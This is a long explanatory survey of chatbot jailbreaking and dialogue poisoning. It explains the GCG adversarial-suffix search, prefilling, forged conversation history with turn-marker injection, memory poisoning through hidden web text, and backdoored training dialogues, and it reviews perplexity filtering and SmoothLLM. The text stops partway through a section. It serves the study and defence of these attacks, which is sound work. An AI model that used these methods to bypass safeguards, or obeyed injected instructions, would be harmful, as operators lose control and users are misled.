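# Dialogue poisoning and jailbreaking of chatbots: how the attacks work, how they differ and how defences have fared

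## How a chatbot reads a conversation, and what jailbreaking and dialogue poisoning mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text they have received. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons, and businesses that build on the models add their own restrictions. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained or configured it to refuse. *Dialogue poisoning* means planting false or hostile content in what a chatbot treats as its conversation, its memory or its conversational training data. The attacker sometimes does this to jailbreak the model and sometimes to target a user who has asked for nothing forbidden.

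Both kinds of attack depend on how a conversation reaches the model.

### From chat window to model

Each time a user sends a chatbot a message, the application assembles one long text, and the model writes its reply as a continuation of that text. The text, called the *context window*, contains the *system prompt* (standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot), the earlier messages, any documents or saved notes the application has fetched, and the new message. If the application leaves out an earlier message, the model has no other record of it.

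OpenAI (2025) published the exact conversation format for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, while the system message contains such things as the date and the amount of reasoning wanted. Each message begins with a reserved marker and the name of its role, followed by a second marker, the content and a closing marker. The application joins the messages and adds the start of an assistant message, which the model completes.

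If a user asks what 2 + 2 is and then asks, "What about 9 / 2?", the application sends the model the first question again, the model's answer as an assistant message, and then the new question. The application also adds web pages and other fetched material as messages, labelled with the name of the tool that fetched them. Many assistants also have *persistent memory*, notes that the chatbot saves and loads into later conversations. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a standing rule to respond formally.

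The application, never the model, sets each message's role, as OpenAI (2024) explained in the first version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The same document describes "user" as a label for end users' input or as a catch-all for other data, so even a correctly applied "user" label does not guarantee that a user wrote the message. The model has no way to check a label. If a stranger writes a sentence and the application files it as an assistant turn, the model receives exactly what it would have received had it written the sentence itself. The reserved markers help somewhat, because they have their own numbers in the model's vocabulary and a careful application can prevent typed text from turning into one. This protects the boundaries between messages but does not establish who wrote each message.

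The roles do carry different authority. OpenAI ranks them, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, so an instruction in a fetched web page should have the least authority. But the model learned this ranking in training, and no separate software enforces it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The equivalent for language models is *prompt injection*, which means getting a model to treat attacker-controlled content, such as text in a web page, as instructions.

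### Refusal training and safety classifiers

A forbidden request may have to get past two quite different obstacles.

One is inside the model. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, which gives it abilities they want and some they do not. They then train it further on example answers written by people and on people's comparisons of its outputs, and during this later training it learns to refuse some requests. Refusal training changes how the model tends to respond but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, where a jailbreak can recover it.

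Vassilev and colleagues describe two general ways safety training fails. Under "mismatched generalization", a request falls outside what the safety training covered but within the model's abilities. For example, the model can read a question in an uncommon language or a simple cipher but was trained on few examples of refusing one. Under "competing objectives", the attacker sets one trained tendency against another, for example by framing a request so that the tendency to follow the user's instructions conflicts with the tendency to refuse.

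The other obstacle is a *safety classifier*, also called a filter or guardrail, which flags harmful inputs or outputs and can block a request before it reaches the main model or a reply before it reaches the user. The classifier may be a separate model or a probe on the main model's internal activity. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems as layers built around the core model and cites OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard as examples.

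How much a second layer of defence helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If each layer misses one attack in ten, and they miss independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. In the worst case, the second layer misses everything the first one missed, and one attack in ten still gets through.

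Neither layer is much use against an attack that asks for nothing forbidden, and a good deal of dialogue poisoning is of that sort.

### Jailbreaking and poisoning compared

Jailbreaking and poisoning differ in who attacks, whom the attack harms, what it corrupts, and how long the effect lasts. Poisoning has three rows in the table because these details vary with what the attacker poisons.

| | Who attacks | Whom it harms | What it corrupts | How long it lasts |
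|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | The developer or operator whose rule fails, and anyone the user then harms with the output | Possibly nothing beyond the reply itself | Usually one reply or one conversation |
| Poisoned conversation | A third party, another participant or the user | Often an honest user | Messages in the context window | The rest of the conversation |
| Poisoned memory | Usually a third party | The user whose assistant it is | Saved notes | Until someone removes the note |
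| Poisoned training dialogues | Anyone who can get conversations into the training data | Later users of the model | The model itself | Until the developer repairs or replaces the model |

A restaurant might offer its customers a cooking assistant. The owner puts next month's tasting menu in the system prompt so that the assistant can suggest similar recipes, and includes an instruction to keep the menu secret.

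A customer asks for next month's menu, and the assistant refuses. He then asks for a short story in which a waiter reads the dishes aloud, and the assistant writes one with the real dishes in it. This is a jailbreak that uses fiction, which *LLM Jailbreak* lists among the common routes. The entry comes from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The customer is the attacker, and the harm falls on the owner. The system prompt hasn't changed, so the rule is still in place when the next customer starts a conversation. If the owner had added an output filter to block any reply that names one of the dishes, the customer would have had to get past that too, perhaps by asking for descriptions without the names.

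A home cook asks the same assistant to summarise a recipe from an olive oil seller's web page. The seller has hidden a line in the page telling chatbots to remember that the reader prefers its oil, and the assistant saves this as a note. Three weeks later, the cook asks for a salad dressing and the assistant recommends the seller's oil. Microsoft describes this effect in its account of memory poisoning, where the assistant treats the injected note as the user's own preference. The cook attacked nobody and never saw the line, and the menu is still secret. Neither refusal training nor a filter for dangerous content would have stopped this, because recommending olive oil is normal for a cooking assistant.

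The classes overlap when a user poisons the conversation in order to jailbreak the chatbot, since dialogue poisoning is then the method and a jailbreak is the result. Our curious customer might connect to the assistant through its programming interface (API) and submit a partly invented conversation in which the assistant has already given him the starters. He then asks for the main courses. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) notes that anyone with API access can set the earlier assistant replies. It argues that turns can also be forged through an ordinary chat page, where control over the assistant's side of the history had seemed out of reach. An attacker can fill that history with invented examples of compliance, and many-shot prompting does this with a large number of them.

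An early paper to use the phrase had a different victim in mind. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) has a section called "Dialog Poisoning", in which a third party doctors an image or a recording that an unsuspecting user gives to a chatbot. The doctored file makes the model output the attacker's instruction, w, as part of its first reply. Write θ for the model, x₁ and x₂ for the user's first and second inputs, and ‖ for joining texts end to end. The second reply is then

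y₂ = θ(x₁ ‖ w ‖ x₂).

The instruction now sits in the history as something the assistant wrote, and it goes back into the model with every later question. The paper acknowledges that the attack is not stealthy, because the user can see the instruction in the first reply. It also notes that the attack's success depends on how well the model follows instructions and keeps track of a conversation. Other things being equal, improving those two abilities therefore makes the attack more likely to succeed.

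### How published taxonomies draw the lines

"Dialogue poisoning" is not a settled term, and the related vocabulary is just as unsettled. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, which fell into 2,521 distinct groups. One of them, the best-known automated search for adversarial suffixes (strings that make a model comply when appended to a request), appeared under 29 names.

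The closest official category to dialogue poisoning is MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers manipulating the context a model uses to change its behaviour persistently. It has two subtypes. *Thread* covers instructions that last for the rest of a chat thread, which may span several sessions. When people share a thread, such as a Slack channel with an AI agent in it, a single malicious message from one participant may influence how the agent later responds to everyone else. *Memory* covers changes that carry over into future chats. Users can change an assistant's memory through ordinary conversation ("remember my preference for..."), so other text that gets into the conversation can change it in the same way. The names are not used consistently. Microsoft gives the catalogue number of the whole category to "Memory Poisoning", which MITRE lists as only one subtype.

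The word "poisoning" is also used for corrupting training data, which falls outside that family. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) uses "poisoned dialogues" for complete conversations that an attacker inserts into a training set. A model trained on them misbehaves when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the dialogue history. In the paper's counselling case study, each poisoned dialogue contains one, three or fifteen corrupted replies, depending on the version of the attack. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters or the training procedure.

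NIST's glossary confines poisoning attacks to the training stage. By that definition, MITRE's thread and memory poisoning would be kinds of prompt injection. But Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote the glossary, do not fully follow it. Their section on indirect prompt injection has an entry for "knowledge base poisoning", where the attacker corrupts documents that a finished model looks up while in use. This is understandable, because planting a false document where a model will later read it is a kind of poisoning in any ordinary sense of the word.

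Giarrusso and colleagues go furthest in the other direction by including "Data Poisoning Attacks" among their seven families of jailbreak. They use the term for manipulating the conversational context through requests that escalate gradually over several turns, many-shot prompting, and false facts planted in the chat. MITRE lists gradual escalation simply as a jailbreak strategy. Even the Giarrusso scheme does not keep forged history in one family, since text that the model treats as part of its earlier conversation can also fall under "prefix injection", in the family of goal-conflicting attacks.

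The data accompanying the scheme come from 48 master's students in Rome, who attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian-language model. Their tasks included extracting a hidden word, which is similar to the secret menu example. The attacks succeeded in 185 of the 1,364 conversations the researchers labelled. Data poisoning had the highest success rate of the seven families, at 17.2% (34 of 198 conversations), against 15.1% for impersonation and fiction. A two-point gap on one small model is weak evidence for a ranking, especially since most conversations combined several techniques and so counted towards more than one family.

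Sources also disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a bad actor turning the system away from the intent of the user. Iyer and colleagues (May 2026) also keep the two separate, but they define jailbreaking by its objective, which is to bypass safety alignment, and prompt injection by its route, which is through external data. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (June 2026) write that jailbreaking "can be a subclass or goal of prompt injection". OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection and notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

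Sources differ on what to call it when a customer types into his own chat that the assistant should disregard the owner's instructions. Iyer and colleagues call this a jailbreak and not an injection, since no external data is involved. OWASP counts it as both. It can also be both under Vassilev and colleagues' definitions. They count a user's own instructions as "direct" prompt injection when those instructions compete with higher-trust ones, such as the system prompt, and they call the attack a jailbreak if its purpose is to get round restrictions on output.

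Such differences in definition affect counts of attacks. Iyer and colleagues list 316 types of jailbreak and 47 of prompt injection. Under OWASP's definition, all 316 would also be injections, so a reader who relied on the figures alone would badly misjudge how much work exists on injection.

The terms "jailbreak", "prompt injection" and "dialogue poisoning" describe different aspects of an attack, so one attack can fit all three. Much of the confusion comes from treating them as competing names for the same thing. "Jailbreak" refers to the result, which is that the model complies with a request it should have refused. "Prompt injection" refers to the mechanism, in which content ends up working as an instruction. "Dialogue poisoning" refers to what is corrupted. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that "poisoning" alone is not specific enough, because what is corrupted may be training data,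 a document store, a memory or something else.

Better categories may help with detecting jailbreaks. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations and asked whether each was an attempted jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% without their taxonomy in its prompt and 78.0% with it. But every conversation in the test was a real jailbreak, so the result doesn't show whether the longer prompt made GPT-5 better at telling jailbreaks from harmless conversations or just more likely to flag any conversation.

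### Access, success rates and adaptive attackers

How hard an attack is depends on the attacker's access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states, and can calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at what comes back, which at the second level includes the model's numerical scores for the possible next words and at the third is only the finished text. NIST adds "gray-box" for anything in between white-box and black-box. An attack found on a model with public weights may also work on a closed one, as some adversarial suffixes do, so keeping a model's weights private does not by itself protect it from white-box methods.

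These levels were designed for jailbreaks and suit poisoning less well. The olive oil seller controls a page that the assistant will read but never sends the assistant a message. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of control "resource control" and list it separately from query access, control of training data and control of the model. For forged history, it also matters whether the attacker can write assistant turns directly through an API or has only the chat page.

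The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attacker tries ten times for each of ten secret dishes and gets each dish exactly once. The rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests. Only the second figure matters to the owner of the menu. The 17.2% reported by Giarrusso and colleagues is a share of conversations, so we can infer little from it about what a patient attacker could achieve with the same technique.

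A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works across many different forbidden requests. The threshold for "many" varies from study to study, so a claim to have found a universal jailbreak, or to have prevented them all, means little without that threshold.

Defences are also hard to measure. In a *static evaluation*, the tester runs a fixed set of known attacks against the defence. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but a defence can pass by blocking only those attacks. An *adaptive attacker* repeatedly revises the attack in response to how the defence performs. The attacker may be a program or a person, and *red-teaming*, the authorised attempt to break a system in order to find its weaknesses, often relies on people. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive testing can support a claim of robustness, and they give their attackers full knowledge of the design and plenty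 of computing power. This follows an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. For some defences, changing the test raised the attack success rate from near zero to more than 90%.

A standard this demanding tests whether a defence can be broken, but not what resources an attacker needs to break it. A company deciding what to deploy may reasonably care about that too, but Nasr and colleagues deliberately set it aside. They also caution that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they mostly followed each defence's original test procedure. Vassilev and colleagues likewise complain that papers across the field use different assumptions and methods, so their results routinely can't be compared.

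Finally, a defence may block a legitimate request, which is called a *false positive*. If false positives do not count, any defence can reach an attack success rate of zero by blocking every request. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure robustness and ordinary performance together for each new defence. They admit that this makes defences harder to compare, because one may block more attacks while another blocks fewer legitimate requests.

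## The universal adversarial suffix of 2023

Until the middle of 2023, most jailbreaks came from people who tried one wording after another until a chatbot complied. Earlier attempts to automate this had little success, but Zou, Wang and colleagues managed it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), searches for adversarial suffixes to append to forbidden requests. The suffixes are mostly gibberish, but a single one can work on many different requests, and some found using small open models also worked on ChatGPT and other closed systems.

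### The objective

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would control only the opening of the model's reply. They decided against targeting one particular forbidden answer because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would be useless for other requests.

Suppose the restaurant customer wants next month's menu from the cooking assistant. The program would look for a suffix that makes the assistant likely to begin, "Sure, here is next month's menu". After that opening, the most natural continuation is the menu. The opening repeats the request because a program that aimed only for the word "Sure" could succeed with a suffix that tells the assistant to forget the menu and tell a joke.

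Write r for the request, s for the suffix and t for the affirmative opening that matches the request, with ‖ again joining texts. The loss, which the program tries to make as small as possible, is

L(s) = −log p(t | r ‖ s),

where p(t | r ‖ s) is the probability that the model begins its reply with t. For a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses over many requests j and several models m:

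L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(tⱼ | rⱼ ‖ s).

The sum favours suffixes that work fairly well in every case over those that work very well in only one. With two requests, for example, one suffix might give the affirmative opening a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.001 on the second, for a total loss of about 7.0. Another might give it a probability of 0.3 on both, for a total of about 2.4, and the program would keep that one. A suffix that depends on the topic of one request therefore scores badly. Adding more models to the sum also penalises suffixes that depend on the quirks of one model.

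### Searching with gradients

Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. The program cannot try every possible suffix because there are too many. It also cannot improve a suffix by tiny adjustments, as an attacker can with the colours in an image, because it can only swap one whole token for another.

GCG gets round this with a *gradient*, a calculation of how the loss would respond to a very small change in the input. The calculation treats tokens as if they could be blended and estimates which replacements at each position in the suffix would lower the loss most. These estimates are rough because swapping a whole token is a much bigger change than the calculation assumes. The program therefore runs the model on a random selection of the promising replacements, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats.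 Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, which makes GCG a white-box attack. The search is also slow. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) puts the default number of queries at about 256,000 for a single suffix.

An earlier method called AutoPrompt worked in nearly the same way as GCG, except that at each step it considered replacements at only one position in the suffix. GCG considers replacements at every position, and this apparently minor change had a large effect.

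### Success on open models and transfer to closed ones

To test the method, Zou and colleagues wrote a benchmark called AdvBench, which includes 500 harmful requests. For each of two open models, they used 25 requests to find a suffix and then tried it on 100 others. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2. Surprisingly, when GCG searched for a separate suffix for each request on Llama-2, it succeeded on just 56% of them, so requiring one suffix to cover many requests had evidently not weakened the attack.

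To attack the closed models, Zou and colleagues used the program to find suffixes on two or four open models at once, from the Vicuna and Guanaco families. They then sent these suffixes, unchanged, to the closed models with 388 new requests.

| Closed model | Request alone | With one suffix | At least one of four suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
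| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures are in the last column, which counts successes most generously. The attacker gets four attempts at each request, and for PaLM 2 each attempt could succeed on any of eight replies. The single suffix in the table, though called "universal", failed on about 70% of requests to GPT-4.

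A suffix found on Vicuna may have worked on GPT-3.5 because the two models were related. Zou and colleagues pointed out that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, making it in some sense a copy, and that attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies. This fits the especially high figure for GPT-3.5, but it can't be the whole explanation, since PaLM 2 and Claude 1 were also vulnerable. An input filter on Claude 2's chat page may have accounted for some of that model's resistance.

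Success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models was still edging down, because the suffix was becoming too specialised to the open models. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern when suffixes were tried on other requests on the open model Mistral-7B. Suffixes with a low final loss worked on 46.3% of other requests, compared with 71.3% for suffixes whose search had apparently failed.

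There is also some evidence that the most universal suffixes have a similar effect on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of later ones. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 350 GCG suffixes and found that the more universal a suffix was, the more it dominated attention at the point where the model is about to reply. This held even among attempts that ended in refusal, so the dominance was not simply a side effect of success.

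In a small, often overlooked experiment in the original paper, one of the researchers took the requests on which the suffixes had failed with GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each by hand. Nearly all of them then worked.

### Safety training and the first few words

GCG controls only the opening of a reply, but the rest of the forbidden answer usually follows. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this happens because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model produces. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

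The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

The first factor is the probability of the reply's first token, and the second is the probability of everything after it, given that token. If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero and the model looks perfectly safe. But the second factor might still be close to one, in which case anyone who could get the first token in place would get the rest.

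Qi and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence. Refusals are very uniform, with Llama-2-7B-Chat beginning 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A refusal opening also makes a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", presumably because people who write those words rarely go on to help. Finally, the researchers compared the predictions of safety-trained models with those of their base versions, token by token, along harmful replies, and found that the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens.

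This is roughly what ordinary training would produce. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In training by feedback, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

If this account is right, an attacker who can write the opening of the model's reply should not need a suffix. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat by supplying the first tokens of a harmful reply, a technique called *prefilling*. The model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens and in 57.0% when given forty.

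If this account is right, training that reaches further into the reply should also weaken suffix attacks. To test this, the researchers trained the same model on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, and the model's general usefulness hardly changed. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell much further, to under 5%. The prediction therefore held only in part. A suffix may do more than secure the opening, since it remains in the context window and can influence every later token.

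*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes two defences built on the same observation, one protecting only the first two tokens of a reply and the other only the first five. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) refines the account. It reports that when the marker that normally opens an assistant message was inserted partway through a harmful reply, the model's internal activity there separated harmful content from harmless more clearly the deeper the marker was placed. On this evidence, the model still represents the harm long after the opening, but ordinary training does not connect that representation to a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as established. It has the model write a short assessment and a decision before it replies, so that safety depends on these and not on a stock refusal phrase.

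### Perplexity filtering

The most conspicuous weakness of GCG's suffixes is that they look nothing like ordinary writing. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on this within two months. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and *perplexity* is a measure of how improbable a text is overall. The filter lets a prompt of n tokens through only if

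−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < T,

where T is a threshold. A question about salad dressing scores low, and the same question followed by a string of unrelated word fragments scores much higher. A second version of the filter checks short stretches of the prompt separately, so that a long and fluent request can't hide a short burst of gibberish.

On five open models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts passed the basic filter and none passed the second version. But the basic filter also blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the second version about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many false positives for a filter that discards what it flags, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead.

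Jain and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack by adding perplexity to GCG's loss, so that the search had to find text that was both effective and fluent. With enough weight on fluency, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the second version, and by then they worked no better than sending the request alone. Shorter suffixes did somewhat better. They concluded only that the filter had held up against the search methods available in 2023, and left open whether better ones would appear.

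The following month, *AutoDAN* (2023) described a gradient-based search that produces readable suffixes with an average perplexity of 12. The median for ordinary user prompts in the same test was 126, so a perplexity filter with a threshold low enough to catch these suffixes would also block more than half of ordinary prompts.

Later results have followed the same pattern. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind tried a perplexity filter on Gemini. It worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but poorly against one that produces readable text, and the paper warns of false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested a version that checks short stretches of text, set to block only 0.5% of harmless prompts. This filter cut GCG's success almost to zero, but an attack that replaces words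 in the request with others of similar meaning, and adds no suffix, kept much of its success. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found universal suffixes that take little compute to find and are similar in perplexity to ordinary instructions. It suggests that scoring only the end of the prompt would restore some of the filter's effectiveness.

### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues started from a different weakness, the fragility of GCG's suffixes. The search fits a suffix to the model token by token, and a few typing errors are enough to spoil it. Altering 10% of a suffix's characters, by inserting random ones or overwriting a stretch of it, brought the success rate below 1%. An ordinary question usually still makes sense after similar changes.

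SmoothLLM turns this into a defence:

1. It makes several copies of the user's prompt and changes some of the characters in each at random.
2. It sends every copy to the model and checks whether each reply is a jailbreak.
3. It takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies on the winning side.

Taking a vote across several altered copies is a much stronger defence than using one. If each copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, with ten copies the attack succeeds on a majority of them only about 0.6% of the time. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama-2. With enough copies, SmoothLLM reduced both figures to below 1%. Even two copies, which require one more query than usual, reduced Vicuna's figure to between 14% and 40%, depending on how the characters were changed.

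Each extra copy requires another query, and damaging harmless prompts lowers the quality of the answers. In one setting, Llama-2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues also proved a guarantee, but it assumes that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Real suffixes occasionally still work after more changes than that. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, that a small fraction of altered suffixes may still work, and so obtains a weaker guarantee.

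Neither version covers an attack that has no fragile suffix. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six defences that work on the user's input, stresses that a guarantee of this kind holds only when its precondition is met. In the original experiments, Robey and colleagues built an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the ordinary one. But on Vicuna and GPT-4, the defence only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in plain language. *CCJA* (2025) likewise found SmoothLLM effective against GCG and weak against jailbreaks that read as coherent text.

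In one later test, SmoothLLM seemed to make an attack more successful. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that a fluent attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded 86% of the time without SmoothLLM and 95% with it. The voting rule may be one reason, because a majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If a fluent jailbreak survives the random changes 80% of the time, it wins a vote among ten copies about 97% of the time. Scoring errors might also have raised the figure. Robey and colleagues noticed that a heavily altered prompt sometimes makes the model complain that the question is meaningless, and that some automated judges count this complaint as a jailbreak.

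### Suffix attacks in 2025 and 2026

GCG is still a standard test for new defences, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes, but it has become a poor way to break recent models. Nasr and colleagues, who retested published defences in 2025, describe existing automated attacks as slow and expensive and say that human experts routinely outperform them. They call gradient-based methods "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the wording.

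Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models of increasing size. It succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with a model of half a billion parameters, 39.9% with one of a billion, and 4.0% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They attribute the decline to size, but that is hard to establish from three models whose developers and safety training also differed, and their search budget was fairly small. Many GCG studies count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that measure the smallest model's figure would have been 93.3%, so older results that rely on it are probably too high. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), GCG scored 0% on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

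The most informative recent comparison is of prompt injection, not jailbreaking. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) hid instructions in the emails, files and messages that an AI agent reads while doing a task. They used GCG and TAP to search for universal injections against Qwen3-4B. TAP is a black-box method in which one language model proposes wordings, another scores the results, and the program refines the most promising ones. The injections found by GCG worked in 24.1% of runs, and those found by TAP worked in 45.2%. A GCG search took about 22 hours, and a TAP search took 2.4 hours.

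Hofer and colleagues then removed the gradients from GCG and let it propose replacement tokens at random. On the tasks they used for this check, the random version did at least as well as the original, with a success rate of about 33% against 25%. GCG had needed the model's parameters in order to compute the gradients. TAP's advantage, though, depended on having GPT-5 write the attacks. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, TAP's universal injections worked in only 10.7% of runs, a lower rate than GCG's.

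They also repeated the transfer experiment of 2023, using only injections that had already worked on Qwen3-4B. Universal ones succeeded in 36.0% of runs on a larger Qwen model, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Injections therefore still transfer within a model family, but transfer to closed models from other companies has nearly disappeared. Closed models can still be vulnerable to other attacks. TAP, run directly against GPT-5, succeeded in under 5% of runs but broke 30% of the test cases at least once in four attempts. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports jailbreak success rates above 90% on the newer GPT-5.5 with strategies written in ordinary language.

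Gradient search is still producing stronger attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents rewrote and recombined the published algorithms, and the resulting gradient attacks outperformed more than thirty existing ones on open models.

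## Forged conversation history

An attacker who can write the assistant's side of a conversation can add a reply agreeing to a request to the history, instead of searching for a suffix that produces one.

### How an attacker writes the assistant's turns

Many chatbot APIs, including Anthropic's Claude API, rely on the sender to supply the earlier messages with each request. This is cheap to run at scale, but it also lets the sender change any of the assistant's replies or invent new ones.

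One invented reply may be enough to jailbreak a chatbot. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) forged a single assistant turn that discussed a sensitive subject and offered further detail, then accepted the offer as the user. Our restaurant customer could forge a turn in which the assistant describes the style of next month's menu and offers to list the dishes, then say yes. Russinovich and Salem tried 11 forbidden tasks on 18 models and counted a task as a success if any of five attempts worked. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with all 11 tasks and OpenAI's o1 with six. Only the two Llama-2 models refused them all.

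Visitors to ordinary websites can sometimes forge the history too. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that small businesses use to add chatbots to their sites. Eight of them, installed on about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send the whole history with each message and never checked it. Seven of the eight also accepted invented system messages. Forging the history made the chatbots three to eight times as likely to do things their owners hadn't intended, such as writing code. A strictly worded system prompt could block such tasks, but it gave limited protection against attacks on the chatbot's tools. The plugins' dashboards did not show the forged messages, so site owners had little chance of noticing them. After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw, the developer of the most widely used plugin fixed it. The second most used plugin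 is still vulnerable but now logs a warning.

A chat page that accepts only the user's text is a harder target. *Dialogue Injection Attack* proposes typing a message that contains the marker that closes the user's turn, an invented assistant reply, and the marker that opens a new user turn. If the application leaves these markers in, the model receives what looks like several turns. The attacker has to know which conversation format the chatbot uses, but can find out by mixing the markers of two formats in one message and asking the model to repeat its previous reply. Markers that the model has processed as formatting are missing from the repetition. On three open models, this test identified the format about 90% of the time within ten queries.

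Developers could switch to a secret format, but this can make the model worse at following instructions. When the researchers retrained Gemma-2-2B on a different format, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 41.2 to 28.8. The attack's published success rates come from APIs, so they do not show that typed markers work on ChatGPT's page or any other commercial chatbot's page.

### Why the model carries on

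In the text a language model learned from, people who have agreed to do something and started it usually continue. The "first few words" account of safety training concerns the opening of a single reply, but the same tendency to stay consistent also applies across turns.

Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, suggest a further cause, which they call *asymmetric safety alignment*. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in the user's turns, but gives it much less practice at rejecting harmful content in turns labelled as its own. To test this, they put a harmful instruction in a forged assistant turn, followed it with a harmless go-ahead from the user, and sent both to an image-generating version of Gemini. This worked better than established attacks that put everything in the user's turn. The result fits their hypothesis, but a general tendency to continue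 a conversation consistently would also explain it, and they tested only one model.

### The Dialogue Injection Attack

*Dialogue Injection Attack* (March 2025) builds its false histories in two ways.

The continuation version adapts prefilling, which normally requires the attacker to control the start of the model's current reply. Instead, the attacker puts the affirmative opening in an earlier assistant turn, as if the model had stopped partway, and asks it to continue.

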